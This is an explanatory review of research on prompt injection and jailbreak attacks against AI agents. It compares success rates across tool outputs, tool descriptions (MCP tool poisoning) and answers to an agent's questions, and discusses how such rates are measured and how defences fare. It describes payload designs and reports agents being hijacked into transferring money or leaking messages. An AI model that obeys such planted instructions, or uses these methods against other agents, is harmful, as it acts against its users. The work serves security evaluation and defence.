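# Why attacks on AI models that work through one input channel fail through another, and how robustness should be reported

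## Attacks, input channels and attack success rates

A large language model takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces an answer. If software gives it tools, it can also take actions such as sending an email. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and to follow its user's wishes, and attackers try to make it fail at one or the other. Security researchers measure how often the attacks work, and developers, customers and governments use the results to say which models are safer.

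An attack's success depends heavily on the input channel it comes through. Text that gets past a model when a user types it may fail when it appears on a web page the same model is processing, and the reverse also happens. A published success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of attack it counts, where the attacker placed it, and how the researchers calculated the rate.

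### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The attacker is the user, who might disguise a request for instructions for a dangerous procedure as part of a novel. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material the model reads, meant to make the model act against its user's wishes. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains a line, which the traveller never sees, telling any AI that reads it to book a room there.

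*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which oppose the designer's intent, from prompt injections, which oppose the user's. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), makes much the same distinction. Its glossary treats a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, and an "indirect" prompt injection as an attack by a third party who controls some resource the system reads. Indirect prompt injections often harm the user.

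Prompt injection is possible because a model receives its developer's instructions, its user's message and any outside material as one combined input. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections, labels these parts *s* (the system prompt), *u* (the user message) and *d* (data segments, such as web pages and emails). The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as information, but nothing in the design of current models guarantees that it will. The survey uses "prompt injection" to cover more than what NIST calls indirect prompt injection. For example, if a customer talks a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor, the survey counts this as a direct injection because the customer has overridden *s*. Under the survey's definitions, jailbreaks and injections overlap.

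Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in what a safe model would have to detect. In a jailbreak, the attacker usually asks for something the model should give to nobody, but an injected request can be ordinary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which the attacker wants an email assistant to mark a message as read, so that its user misses a contract deadline. Marking email as read is part of the assistant's job, and the only thing wrong with the request is where it came from. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not obviously help it resist requests like this.

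### The channels

A channel is the route by which content reaches a model. Many papers say "surface" instead.

| Channel | Everyday example | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| User message | A student types a question into a chat app | The user |
| Audio | A driver asks a phone assistant for directions | The user, or anyone the microphone picks up |
| Image | A diner photographs a menu and asks for a translation | The user, or whoever made the thing in the picture |
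| Retrieved document | An office assistant looks up the leave policy in the company's files | Anyone who can add or edit a file |
| Tool output | An email tool returns the latest messages in an inbox | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Tool description | A short text tells the model what a calendar tool does and how to call it | Whoever supplies the tool |

The payload is the adversarial text, regardless of where the attacker puts it. The same payload can go unchanged into an email, a shared file or a tool description.

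Channels differ partly because developers intend them to. Damianakis and Psounis summarise the documents in which several vendors rank the sources a model reads by authority. User messages rank in the middle. Tool outputs, retrieved documents and web pages have no authority, so a model should never follow instructions in them. Tool descriptions rank high if they are the developer's own, but those that arrive through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting outside tools, have no more authority than a web page. The ranking summarises what vendors intend, and they disagree on details, but it gives a reason to expect the same sentence to have different effects in different channels.

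Modality is the form of the input (text, audio or image), which is separate from its channel. A photograph from the user and a screenshot returned by a browsing tool share a modality but come through different channels. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that such models usually pass each kind of input through its own encoder, a component that turns pixels or sound into numbers, before combining the results. Modality matters because each encoder has its own weaknesses. For example, pixel changes too small for a person to see can mislead the image encoder even when the picture contains no readable words. The evidence is uneven across modalities, since 58 of the 65 studies for which Jain and colleagues tabulate details involve images or video and only 9 involve audio.

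### Counting successes

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A scenario here is one combination of a situation and an attacker's goal, for instance an assistant summarising an inbox while an email in it asks for the user's bank details. Suppose researchers try *K* attacks in each of *n* scenarios, and let $y_{it}$ be 1 if attempt *t* in scenario *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

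$$\text{ASR per attempt} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{K} y_{it}, \qquad \text{ASR per scenario} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t}\, y_{it}.$$

The second formula counts a scenario as broken if any attempt in it works.

In a hypothetical test of 10 scenarios with 10 attempts each, 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, with six in one scenario, four in another and two in a third. The ASR is 12% per attempt and 30% per scenario, since three of the 10 scenarios had at least one success. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. If the per-attempt rate stayed at 12%, the per-scenario rate would be 20% if the 12 successes fell in two scenarios and 100% if every scenario had at least one.

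The same gap appears in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, where attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked in 0.5% of attempts but succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%). They counted every chat as an attempt, including the many that contestants never submitted for judging.

The literature has no settled convention. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name "attack success rate" suggests a share of attacks when, in the jailbreak studies they discuss, it is a share of goals. *Goal* in their usage is the harmful request an attacker wants answered. The ambiguity lets researchers raise a rate by trying more often. If each independent attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

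$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 1% with a single attempt to about 60% with 90. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method was declared more effective than another, although it had 392 tries per request and the other had one.

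The formula holds for one goal at a time and can give wrong predictions when applied to an average. In the invented log, the average success rate is 12%, so the formula predicts that ten attempts per scenario would break 72% of scenarios. They broke only 30%, because all the successful attempts were in three scenarios and the other seven resisted every attempt. The same rate per attempt can therefore come from a small weakness in every scenario or a large one in a few, and these need different fixes.

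Somebody or something also has to decide what counts as a success. For jailbreaks this is commonly another language model, which reads the answer and judges whether it gave the forbidden help. If the judge catches a share TPR of real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of failures, then an attack whose true rate is α will show, on average, a rate of

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

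Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two, it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. They discuss comparisons between models and between attack methods, but the same algebra applies to input channels. A judge that is less accurate on replies to spoken requests than on replies to typed ones would report a difference between the channels where none exists.

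### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. It simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel agency, and an office suite with email, calendar and files. Each setting has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks make 240 pairs, and the original version had 629 pairs across all four settings. The total has since passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

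In each pair, the agent works on the user's task and finds the payload in data that a tool returns, at a spot where an outsider could plausibly have written it. A short program then checks the simulated world to see whether, for example, the money was transferred or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program instead of a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met. Only the last is an ASR, and the other two matter because an agent that isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's task will also have a low ASR.

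AgentDojo's standard test makes one attempt per pair, so the rates per attempt and per scenario are the same. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) regards testing only one attempt as a limitation. An attacker who can easily try again will succeed more often, and in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* the average success rate over five injection tasks rose from 57% to 80% with 25 attempts at each. The standard test also covers only one channel, tool output, so researchers who want to compare channels have to add the others themselves.

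### Three meanings of "transfer"

An attack transfers when it works somewhere other than where its author developed it. The term "transfer" covers three separate questions, and each needs its own experiment.

To test whether an attack works on another model, researchers keep the attack and the channel the same and change the model. Dziemian and colleagues did this with 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a red-teaming competition, rerunning them on 15 models. This kind of test shows whether models share a weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks on robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Because the channel stays the same, these reruns don't show whether a model that resists a poisoned email would also resist a poisoned tool description.

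Some tests keep the model fixed and check whether the same payload works through another channel. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo and put a byte-identical payload in either the tool's output or its description. The user's task, the attacker's goal, the available tools and the success check all stayed the same, so any difference in ASR came from where the payload was placed. This is the cleanest way to learn whether a model treats two channels differently, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous either channel is, because a real attacker has no reason to use the same wording in both.

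Researchers can also test whether a method still works after it is rebuilt for another channel. A method here is the general ploy, or the automated search that produces payloads, so the payload itself may be quite different. For example, a team might take a search procedure that finds effective typed jailbreaks and rerun it to produce speech. The result shows how exposed the new channel is to an attacker who puts effort into adapting the attack. But because the payload and channel have both changed, the experiment cannot show how much of a difference is due to the channel, which is why Sakib and colleagues avoided specialised attacks. A failure is also harder to interpret, since the method may have been rebuilt badly.

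Some experiments fall between these categories. Reading a typed jailbreak aloud keeps the words but adds a voice, an accent and a pace, so the payload carries over almost unchanged. An image attack made of altered pixels has no words to move, so researchers can only test whether it works on other models and whether its method can be rebuilt. Other papers use "transfer" more broadly. *GhostPrompt* (2026) examines whether one text prompt stays effective alongside many different images, and a review of image classifiers, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), distinguishes transfer across models, datasets and domains.

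### What a failed attack shows

An attack failing on a channel shows that this attack fails there. It does not show that the channel is safe. The reason is that "safe" is a claim about every attack somebody might send. Damianakis and Psounis write the attacker's aim as finding the text *x* with the highest chance of success,

$$\sup_{x}\; \Pr[\text{the attacker's goal is met} \mid x],$$

and they put the number of possible texts of just 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) at around 10²⁵⁰. A test measures the chance of success for a handful of these. Whatever rate it finds, setting aside sampling error and mistakes by the judge, is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve.

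A few failures are weak evidence of robustness, even against the attack that was tried. An attack that works 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. The result also depends on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single setting of the methods it tested failed on harmful requests that succeeded with other settings.

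The largest gap in success rates is between borrowed attacks and adaptive ones, which the attacker has revised in response to the particular model, channel or defence. A payload carried over unchanged from another channel is a borrowed attack. Nasr and colleagues complain that most evaluations replay a fixed list of old attacks or run a generic search with little computing power, and that low success rates under those conditions are close to meaningless. They broke 12 published defences, most of them at rates above 90%, although the rates first reported for most of the defences were near zero.

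Failed attacks can still be evidence that a channel is robust. That evidence is much stronger when skilled people who know the channel well spend weeks on it without success than when a single payload written for another channel fails. Measured attack success rates can also overstate the risk. The competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' study could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, which few real attackers could do.

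How much the inference matters in practice is an empirical question. If attacks that failed on a channel usually still failed after someone rebuilt them for it, an attack borrowed from another channel would be a fair, low-effort test.

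## The same payload in a tool's output and in its description

An attacker who supplies a tool to an AI agent controls both the tool's description and its output. Sakib and colleagues tested the same payload in each on 13 models and found that the models' safety ranking on one channel poorly predicted their ranking on the other.

### What a tool description is

A weather tool's description might state that the tool returns a five-day forecast and needs a city name. Under the Model Context Protocol, the agent's software connects to a server, which sends the names and descriptions of its tools. As Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *MCPTox*, the software loads these into the model's context before the user asks for anything. A tool's output reaches the model only if the model calls the tool.

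Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. The attack can work without the poisoned tool ever running. For example, a calendar tool's description could contain a rule about where to send copies of the user's emails, and a model that accepted the rule would apply it when using a trustworthy email tool.

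Models have some reason to follow instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, collected 125 harmless descriptions, mostly from public servers, at least six of which direct the model to a different tool. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) traces the weakness to the planning stage, when the agent works out its steps from the descriptions and can mistake a planted instruction for a requirement of the user's task. The user is unlikely to notice the planted instruction because client software usually hides descriptions (*mcp tool poisoning*, blog post, 2025).

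Operators can't withhold descriptions, because a model cannot choose a tool whose description it has never seen. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) makes this point and reports an attack through a description that worked in all 40 runs on each of two models. The researchers also tried the attack in a separate field that holds a server's general instructions. It failed in all 40 runs under one agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools) because that framework does not pass the field to the model. Once they changed the framework to pass it on, the attack worked every time.

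### Two rankings of the same models

Sakib and colleagues tested each of 13 models from six developers in all four AgentDojo suites (banking, Slack, travel and office work). The payload presented the attacker's goal as a step the model had to complete before the tool would work properly. The researchers made one attempt per channel for each pairing of a user's task with an attacker's goal, 6,830 attempts in all, so ASR here is the share of pairings in which the attack succeeded.

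The table shows each model's average ASR over the four suites, with models listed from safest to least safe on tool outputs. The last column gives the underestimation error, explained below.

| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, description | Safety rank, output | Safety rank, description | Underestimation error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 1 | 6 | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 2 | 13 | 65.8 |
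| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% | 3 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 4 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 5 | 1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | 6 | 2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 7 | 7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 8 | 10 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | 9 | 8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 10 | 11 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 11 | 5 | 1.4 |
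| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 12 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 13 | 12 | 0.0 |

Moving the payload from a tool's output to its description raised Gemini-3-Flash's ASR from 8.8% to 74.6% but cut GPT-4.1's from 54.9% to 6.8%. A customer who compared the two models only on tool-output attacks would pick Gemini-3-Flash, even though GPT-4.1 resisted description attacks better, and by a wider margin.

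A ranking inversion is a pair of models whose safety order differs between the two channels. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and 35 of them (44.9%) were inverted, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. About half would be inverted if the two rankings were unrelated, so the researchers could infer little about which of two models was safer on one channel from knowing which was safer on the other. By suite, the share of inverted pairs was 38.5% in travel, 48.7% in Slack, 55.1% in banking and 57.7% in office work.

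If we leave out Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the two models with the largest shifts towards descriptions, 19 of the remaining 55 pairs (34.5%) are still inverted, so a few extreme models don't account for all the inversions. Some inversions are between models that score nearly the same on one channel, such as Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B on tool outputs, and a different sample of tasks could easily undo them.

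Averaged over all models and suites, the payload worked somewhat more often in tool outputs (37.5%) than in tool descriptions (31.5%). Someone who saw only these averages might conclude that the channel makes only a modest difference.

### How much a test of tool outputs misses

A swap in the ranking doesn't show how much risk a single-channel test has overlooked. Sakib and colleagues measure this with what they call the underestimation error. In each suite they take the higher of a model's two rates and subtract its rate on tool outputs, then average over the suites. For model *m* and suite *s*,

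$$E_m=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\Big[\max\big(\text{ASR}_{\text{output}}(m,s),\ \text{ASR}_{\text{description}}(m,s)\big)-\text{ASR}_{\text{output}}(m,s)\Big].$$

The error is zero for models such as GPT-4.1 that are at least as vulnerable through outputs as through descriptions in every suite. Qwen3-32B has almost the same average on both channels, but its error is 5.8 points because descriptions were riskier in the banking and office work suites and outputs were riskier in the other two.

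The mean error is 9.1 percentage points and the median is 1.4. Most of that gap comes from two models, Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4), which together contribute about 81% of the total error. Without them, the mean falls to 2.1 points. Five of the 13 models have no error. Testing only tool outputs therefore gave roughly the right level of risk for most of these models but was badly wrong for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

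Those two models also looked safest on tool outputs, where only they had an ASR below 10%. GPT-5.4 did not follow the payload once in 403 attempts. That could mean that it resisted the payload or that it seldom called the attacker's tool, since a model sees a tool's output only after calling the tool. Either way, the rate fairly measures what happened to the user, but only resistance would carry over to a tool that the agent has to use.

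The small errors deserve less attention because the formula always takes the higher rate, so chance differences can only raise the error. DeepSeek-V3's error of 0.7 points comes from two extra successes among 70 attempts in one suite.

### Predicting the riskier channel

Testing every channel in every new setting costs money, so a tester might hope to learn a model's weak channel once and reuse the answer. Sakib and colleagues tested this by setting aside one of four suites at a time. For each model, they averaged each channel's rates over the other three suites and predicted that the channel with the higher average would also be riskier in the one set aside. The prediction was right in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%).

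With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59.6% to 92.3%. Always guessing "tool output" would have been right in 34 of the 52 cases (65.4%), which is inside that interval. The prediction's whole advantage over this simpler rule comes from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, for which the prediction was right all eight times and the rule was always wrong. On the other 11 models, the prediction was right 32 times out of 44, and the rule 34 times. The prediction was wrong about Qwen3-32B in all four suites. A strong tendency towards one channel does seem to persist across kinds of task, but these results don't justify trusting the prediction for a model whose two rates are close.

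The researchers also found that a tester who attacked the predicted channel would succeed 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for one who always attacked through tool outputs. They estimated the gain at 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 18.2, so the true gain could be zero.

When Sakib and colleagues chose the channel for a new developer's models using only models from other developers, attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than if they had always used tool outputs. Knowing the developer would not be enough to predict the better channel either, since OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was far more vulnerable to attacks in tool outputs and its GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions.

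A few direct trials were more useful. An attacker who tried both channels on five sampled pairings of tasks and goals, then used the channel where the model had done worse, had a success rate of 44.1% on the remaining pairings. That rate matches the prediction from three whole suites, and the method requires no earlier data about the model.

### The model, the channel and the attacker's goal

The swapped rankings suggest that a channel's effect depends on the model, and Sakib and colleagues tested this statistically. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds of an attack succeeding:

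$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{success})=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{model}}+\beta_{\text{channel}}+\beta_{\text{suite}}+\beta_{\text{goal}}.$$

In this version, some models can be weaker than others, and descriptions can be riskier or safer than outputs, but the channel must shift every model's log-odds by the same amount. Adding a term, $\beta_{\text{model}\times\text{channel}}$, lets the shift differ from model to model. The standard measure of improvement, twice the gain in log-likelihood, was 1,036.4. If the extra term were useless, it would be around 12, the number of parameters added.

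The corresponding probability, about 3 in 10²¹⁴, assumes that the 6,830 attempts are independent, which isn't quite true because the same tasks recur across models and channels. But no plausible correction would bring 1,036 down to near 12, and the table of models already shows large shifts in both directions.

Models differed more in which attackers' goals they fell for than in which channels they were weak on. One model may readily send money and another readily leak a message, whichever channel carries the payload. A benchmark with different goals might therefore also rank the models differently, even if it used only one channel.

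### Three defences on both channels

Sakib and colleagues asked the same question about defences by testing three that come with AgentDojo, using three models in the banking suite. One defence repeats the user's request during the task so that the model keeps track of it. Another, called spotlighting, puts markers around text from outside sources to help the model treat it as information rather than instructions. The third filters which tools the model may see.

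| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, description | User tasks completed with no attack present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request as a defence cut successful attacks through tool outputs by more than 40%. It did not help against attacks through tool descriptions, which succeeded slightly more often.

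Marking untrusted text failed on both channels in this test. Sakib and colleagues write in their introduction that both of these defences "substantially reduce" attacks through tool outputs, but in their own results the attack success rate was 18.1% without marking and 17.4% with it. A drop of 0.7 points, on three models and one suite, is no evidence of an effect.

The tool filter stopped every attack by hiding the attacker's tool from the model, which could then neither read the tool's description nor call it. But the filter also hid tools that the user's task needed, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%.

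The three models in this test were much more vulnerable to attacks through descriptions than through outputs, unlike the 13 models as a group, so the table may not show how well the defences would work on a model like GPT-4.1. But *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of agents built into web browsers, also found a difference between the channels. Removing the text that tools returned stopped nearly all attacks through outputs, but attacks could still come through descriptions.

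### One payload, two channels and uneven samples

Every result in the main experiment depends on one payload template. The template describes a step to complete before the tool will work, which fits more naturally in a description than in an output, since the model reads the output after the tool has run. Different wording might have changed which channel worked better against some models.

Sakib and colleagues varied the payload only in tool descriptions, and only on models they already knew were weak there. The full version worked 42.2% of the time. Removing any one of four persuasive elements, such as the urgency or the justification, raised the rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%, and the attacker's bare instruction still worked 21.7% of the time. So the weakness does not depend on any one phrase. The researchers acknowledge that another payload might produce different rankings.

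A repeat of the comparison outside AgentDojo used four models and four simple scenarios. Gemini-3-Flash was again weaker on descriptions and GPT-4.1 on outputs. Llama-3.3-70B had been far weaker on outputs in the main study, but here the payload worked 75% of the time in descriptions and 25% in outputs. Each rate comes from running four scenarios five times, so one or two scenarios could account for the change. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to treat weakness on outputs as a fixed trait of a model.

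The main study tested five models on 403 pairings per channel and the other eight on only 175. In the Slack suite, those eight had just 25 pairings each, so a single attempt changes a success rate by four percentage points. This doesn't cast doubt on the largest effects (GPT-4.1 went from 24 successes out of 25 to one), but it makes the middle of the rankings less certain. Some comparisons are also between models tested on different sets of tasks.

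The experiment did not include user messages, images or retrieved documents. The 44.9% figure applies to one pair of channels, and agreement could be higher or lower for other pairs.

### What other payloads do

Other studies of tool descriptions used different payloads, and their results show how much the choice of payload matters. Wang and colleagues built *MCPTox* from 353 tools on 45 real servers, with more than 1,300 test cases written specifically for descriptions. An attack succeeded only if the agent misused a legitimate tool. The average ASR across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was the most vulnerable at 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attack, and even the one that refused most often did so in under 3% of cases.

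The researchers also took payloads from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks through tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these payloads worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for payloads written for descriptions. With reasoning off, the rates were 0.0% and 14.0%. Testing with only the InjecAgent payloads would have made Qwen3-8B look almost immune to poisoned descriptions.

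Wang and colleagues suggest that a payload in a tool's output benefits from being the last thing the model has read. They suggest that a payload in a description, which is one entry in a long list, needs a condition telling the model when to act. But when Sakib and colleagues removed the condition from their payload, its success rate in descriptions rose from 42.2% to 51.7%. The condition therefore isn't a general requirement, though it may matter in some settings, since the two teams used different models and payloads.

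*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) seems to contradict Sakib and colleagues. Syed and Yasaei tested 10 open-weight models and found tool descriptions riskier than tool outputs in nine. Among models that developers advertise for agent work, attacks succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% in outputs. For the rest, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%. Three models appear in both studies, and for all three, the channel where attacks succeeded more often differs between the studies.

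| Model | Sakib and colleagues: output | Sakib and colleagues: description | Syed and Yasaei: output | Syed and Yasaei: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 8.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 1.4% | 53.3% |

Syed and Yasaei matched payloads exactly between user messages and tools, but they compared descriptions with outputs using 50 cases written for descriptions and 24 different cases written for outputs. Their design therefore doesn't support describing this as a comparison of the same payload in two places. Some of the gap must come from the attacks themselves, and the output attacks may have been weaker. Sakib and colleagues have better evidence on the narrow question of what moving a payload does. The disagreement between the two studies also supports Sakib and colleagues' finding that content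 matters more than position, since changing the attacks and test set-up reversed which channel looked riskier for all three models.

### Newer models and unchecked descriptions

The most recent figures come from Shaikh and Montaruli, who ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models through 12 agent frameworks in July 2026. Twenty-six of the scenarios used the tool's description field, and the rest used other parts of its listing, its output or similar routes. Overall, 22.9% of the attacks worked. Success rates by model ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%.

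Among Anthropic's models, which Sakib and colleagues did not test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in 14.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 gave in 1.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs (42%), citing the poisoned description, whereas refusal rates in *MCPTox* were under 3%. However, the scenarios all draw on published techniques, and Shaikh and Montaruli warn that newer models may have encountered similar attacks in training. They also did not put identical payloads in outputs and descriptions, so the results don't show whether the ranking inversions persist among the newest models.

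Nearly all the resistance came from the models. None of the 12 frameworks inspected descriptions before passing them on. One blocked 14 scenarios by rejecting any tool with the same name as another, but an attacker could avoid that rule by picking a new name. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of the 125 harmless descriptions, usually because they included an instruction to use another tool.

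They reported the problem in five disclosures to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the protocol's software kit said the host application should provide protection by reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, replied that its library is meant to pass descriptions along unchanged. Microsoft and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, said they treat connected servers as trusted. deepset expects users to vet outside servers, although most users never see the descriptions they would need to check.

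## The same instruction from a user, from a tool and in answer to the agent's question

An agent sometimes has to ask its user a question, such as which of two colleagues to email, before it can finish a job. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *ASPI* and found that most were easier to attack at that point. A payload that almost never worked against OpenAI's o3 in an ordinary tool output worked a third of the time in the answer to o3's question.

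### How ASPI separates the question from the channel

The researchers, most of them connected with the data company Scale AI, built 728 scenarios from the user tasks and attacker goals in AgentDojo. They made a second version of each user task that leaves out one necessary detail. For example, a request for the time of the next yoga class became a request for the time of the next class. The agent cannot find the missing detail with its other tools, so it has to call a tool that asks the user a question. Another language model answers as the user.

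Each scenario ran under eight conditions.

| Where the attacker's instruction appears | Agent has the full request | Agent has asked a question |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (no attack) | Ordinary task | Ordinary task |
| Tool output | In data that a tool returns | In data that a tool returns |
| Answer from the question tool | Not applicable | After the missing detail |
| User message | Added to the request, or sent as a second message | Worked into the user's reply |

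Sehwag and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack gains from the agent's state (having just asked a question) or from the channel. Let *T* be the ASR through tool outputs and *A* the ASR through the question tool's answer. The total rise then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{asked}}-T_{\text{full}}=\underbrace{(T_{\text{asked}}-T_{\text{full}})}_{\text{state}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{asked}}-T_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{channel}}.$$

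In the first bracket, the payload stays in a tool output and only the state changes. In the second, the agent has asked a question in both cases and only the channel changes. All runs that involve a question share the same conversation up to that question, so earlier steps cannot cause differences between them.

The split works only if the wording stays the same across channels. Scale AI's *ASPI Benchmark*, the code documentation, specifies the same payload for tool outputs and for answers to the agent's questions, a stock AgentDojo text that presents the attacker's goal as important. The paper's appendix is less clear, and describes the simulated user as working the goal into its replies. If that happened in this condition too, part of the apparent channel effect would be due to wording.

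### Ten models before and after asking

The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal was met. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Tool output | Answer to agent's question | User's first message | State effect | Channel effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 75.7% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 54.0% | +0.2 | +4.7 |
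| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 12.0% | 66.3% | 0.0 | +12.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% | 74.7% | +2.3 | +20.6 |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% | 33.5% | −1.2 | +32.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% | 84.5% | +5.0 | +28.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 42.2% | 29.8% | −2.5 | +27.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% | −4.6 | +50.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% | −7.8 | +26.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 77.3% | 65.5% | −16.1 | +26.3 |

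The channel accounts for nearly all of the rise. Having asked a question made the two Gemini models slightly more vulnerable to payloads in tool outputs, but made DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 less vulnerable. For the other five models, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The effects don't equal the difference between the first two columns because the tool-output column covers all 728 scenarios, while the effects cover only those in which the model asked a question (54% to 81%, depending on the model). This matters most for Kimi K2.5. In the scenarios where it asked a question, asking lowered its ASR through tool outputs from about 16.8% to 12.2%. The columns show an apparent rise from 11.1% to 12.2% because the 11.1% also includes scenarios where it didn't ask.

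Sehwag and colleagues suggest that some models become more cautious after asking a question. DeepSeek V3.2 also completed fewer ordinary tasks after asking (59.1%, down from 80.1%), so it may have been doing less of everything. That explanation does not fit Kimi K2.5, which completed more ordinary tasks after asking.

The models' ranking changed much less than in Sakib and colleagues' comparison of tool outputs with tool descriptions, where 44.9% of pairs changed order. Between tool outputs and answers to the agent's question, 5 of the 45 pairs changed order, and four of those involved Claude Opus 4.7. Six of the ten models had tool-output rates of 2.2% or less, too close together to rank with much confidence. Still, a customer who chose a model by its tool-output results would have made a reasonable choice but badly misjudged the model's risk.

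The successful attacks were also hard to notice. According to a language model's classification of the transcripts, many agents completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Siegel (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* that a test of the user's task alone would count such a run as a success.

### Claude Opus 4.7

The paper describes the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 as near zero in both settings, but elsewhere says the model degrades once it has asked a question. The figures support the first description, since the payload worked 2.1% of the time in tool outputs and 2.2% in answers. In the scenarios where the model asked a question, the rate was 0.9 percentage points lower through answers than through tool outputs, a difference of about four scenarios.

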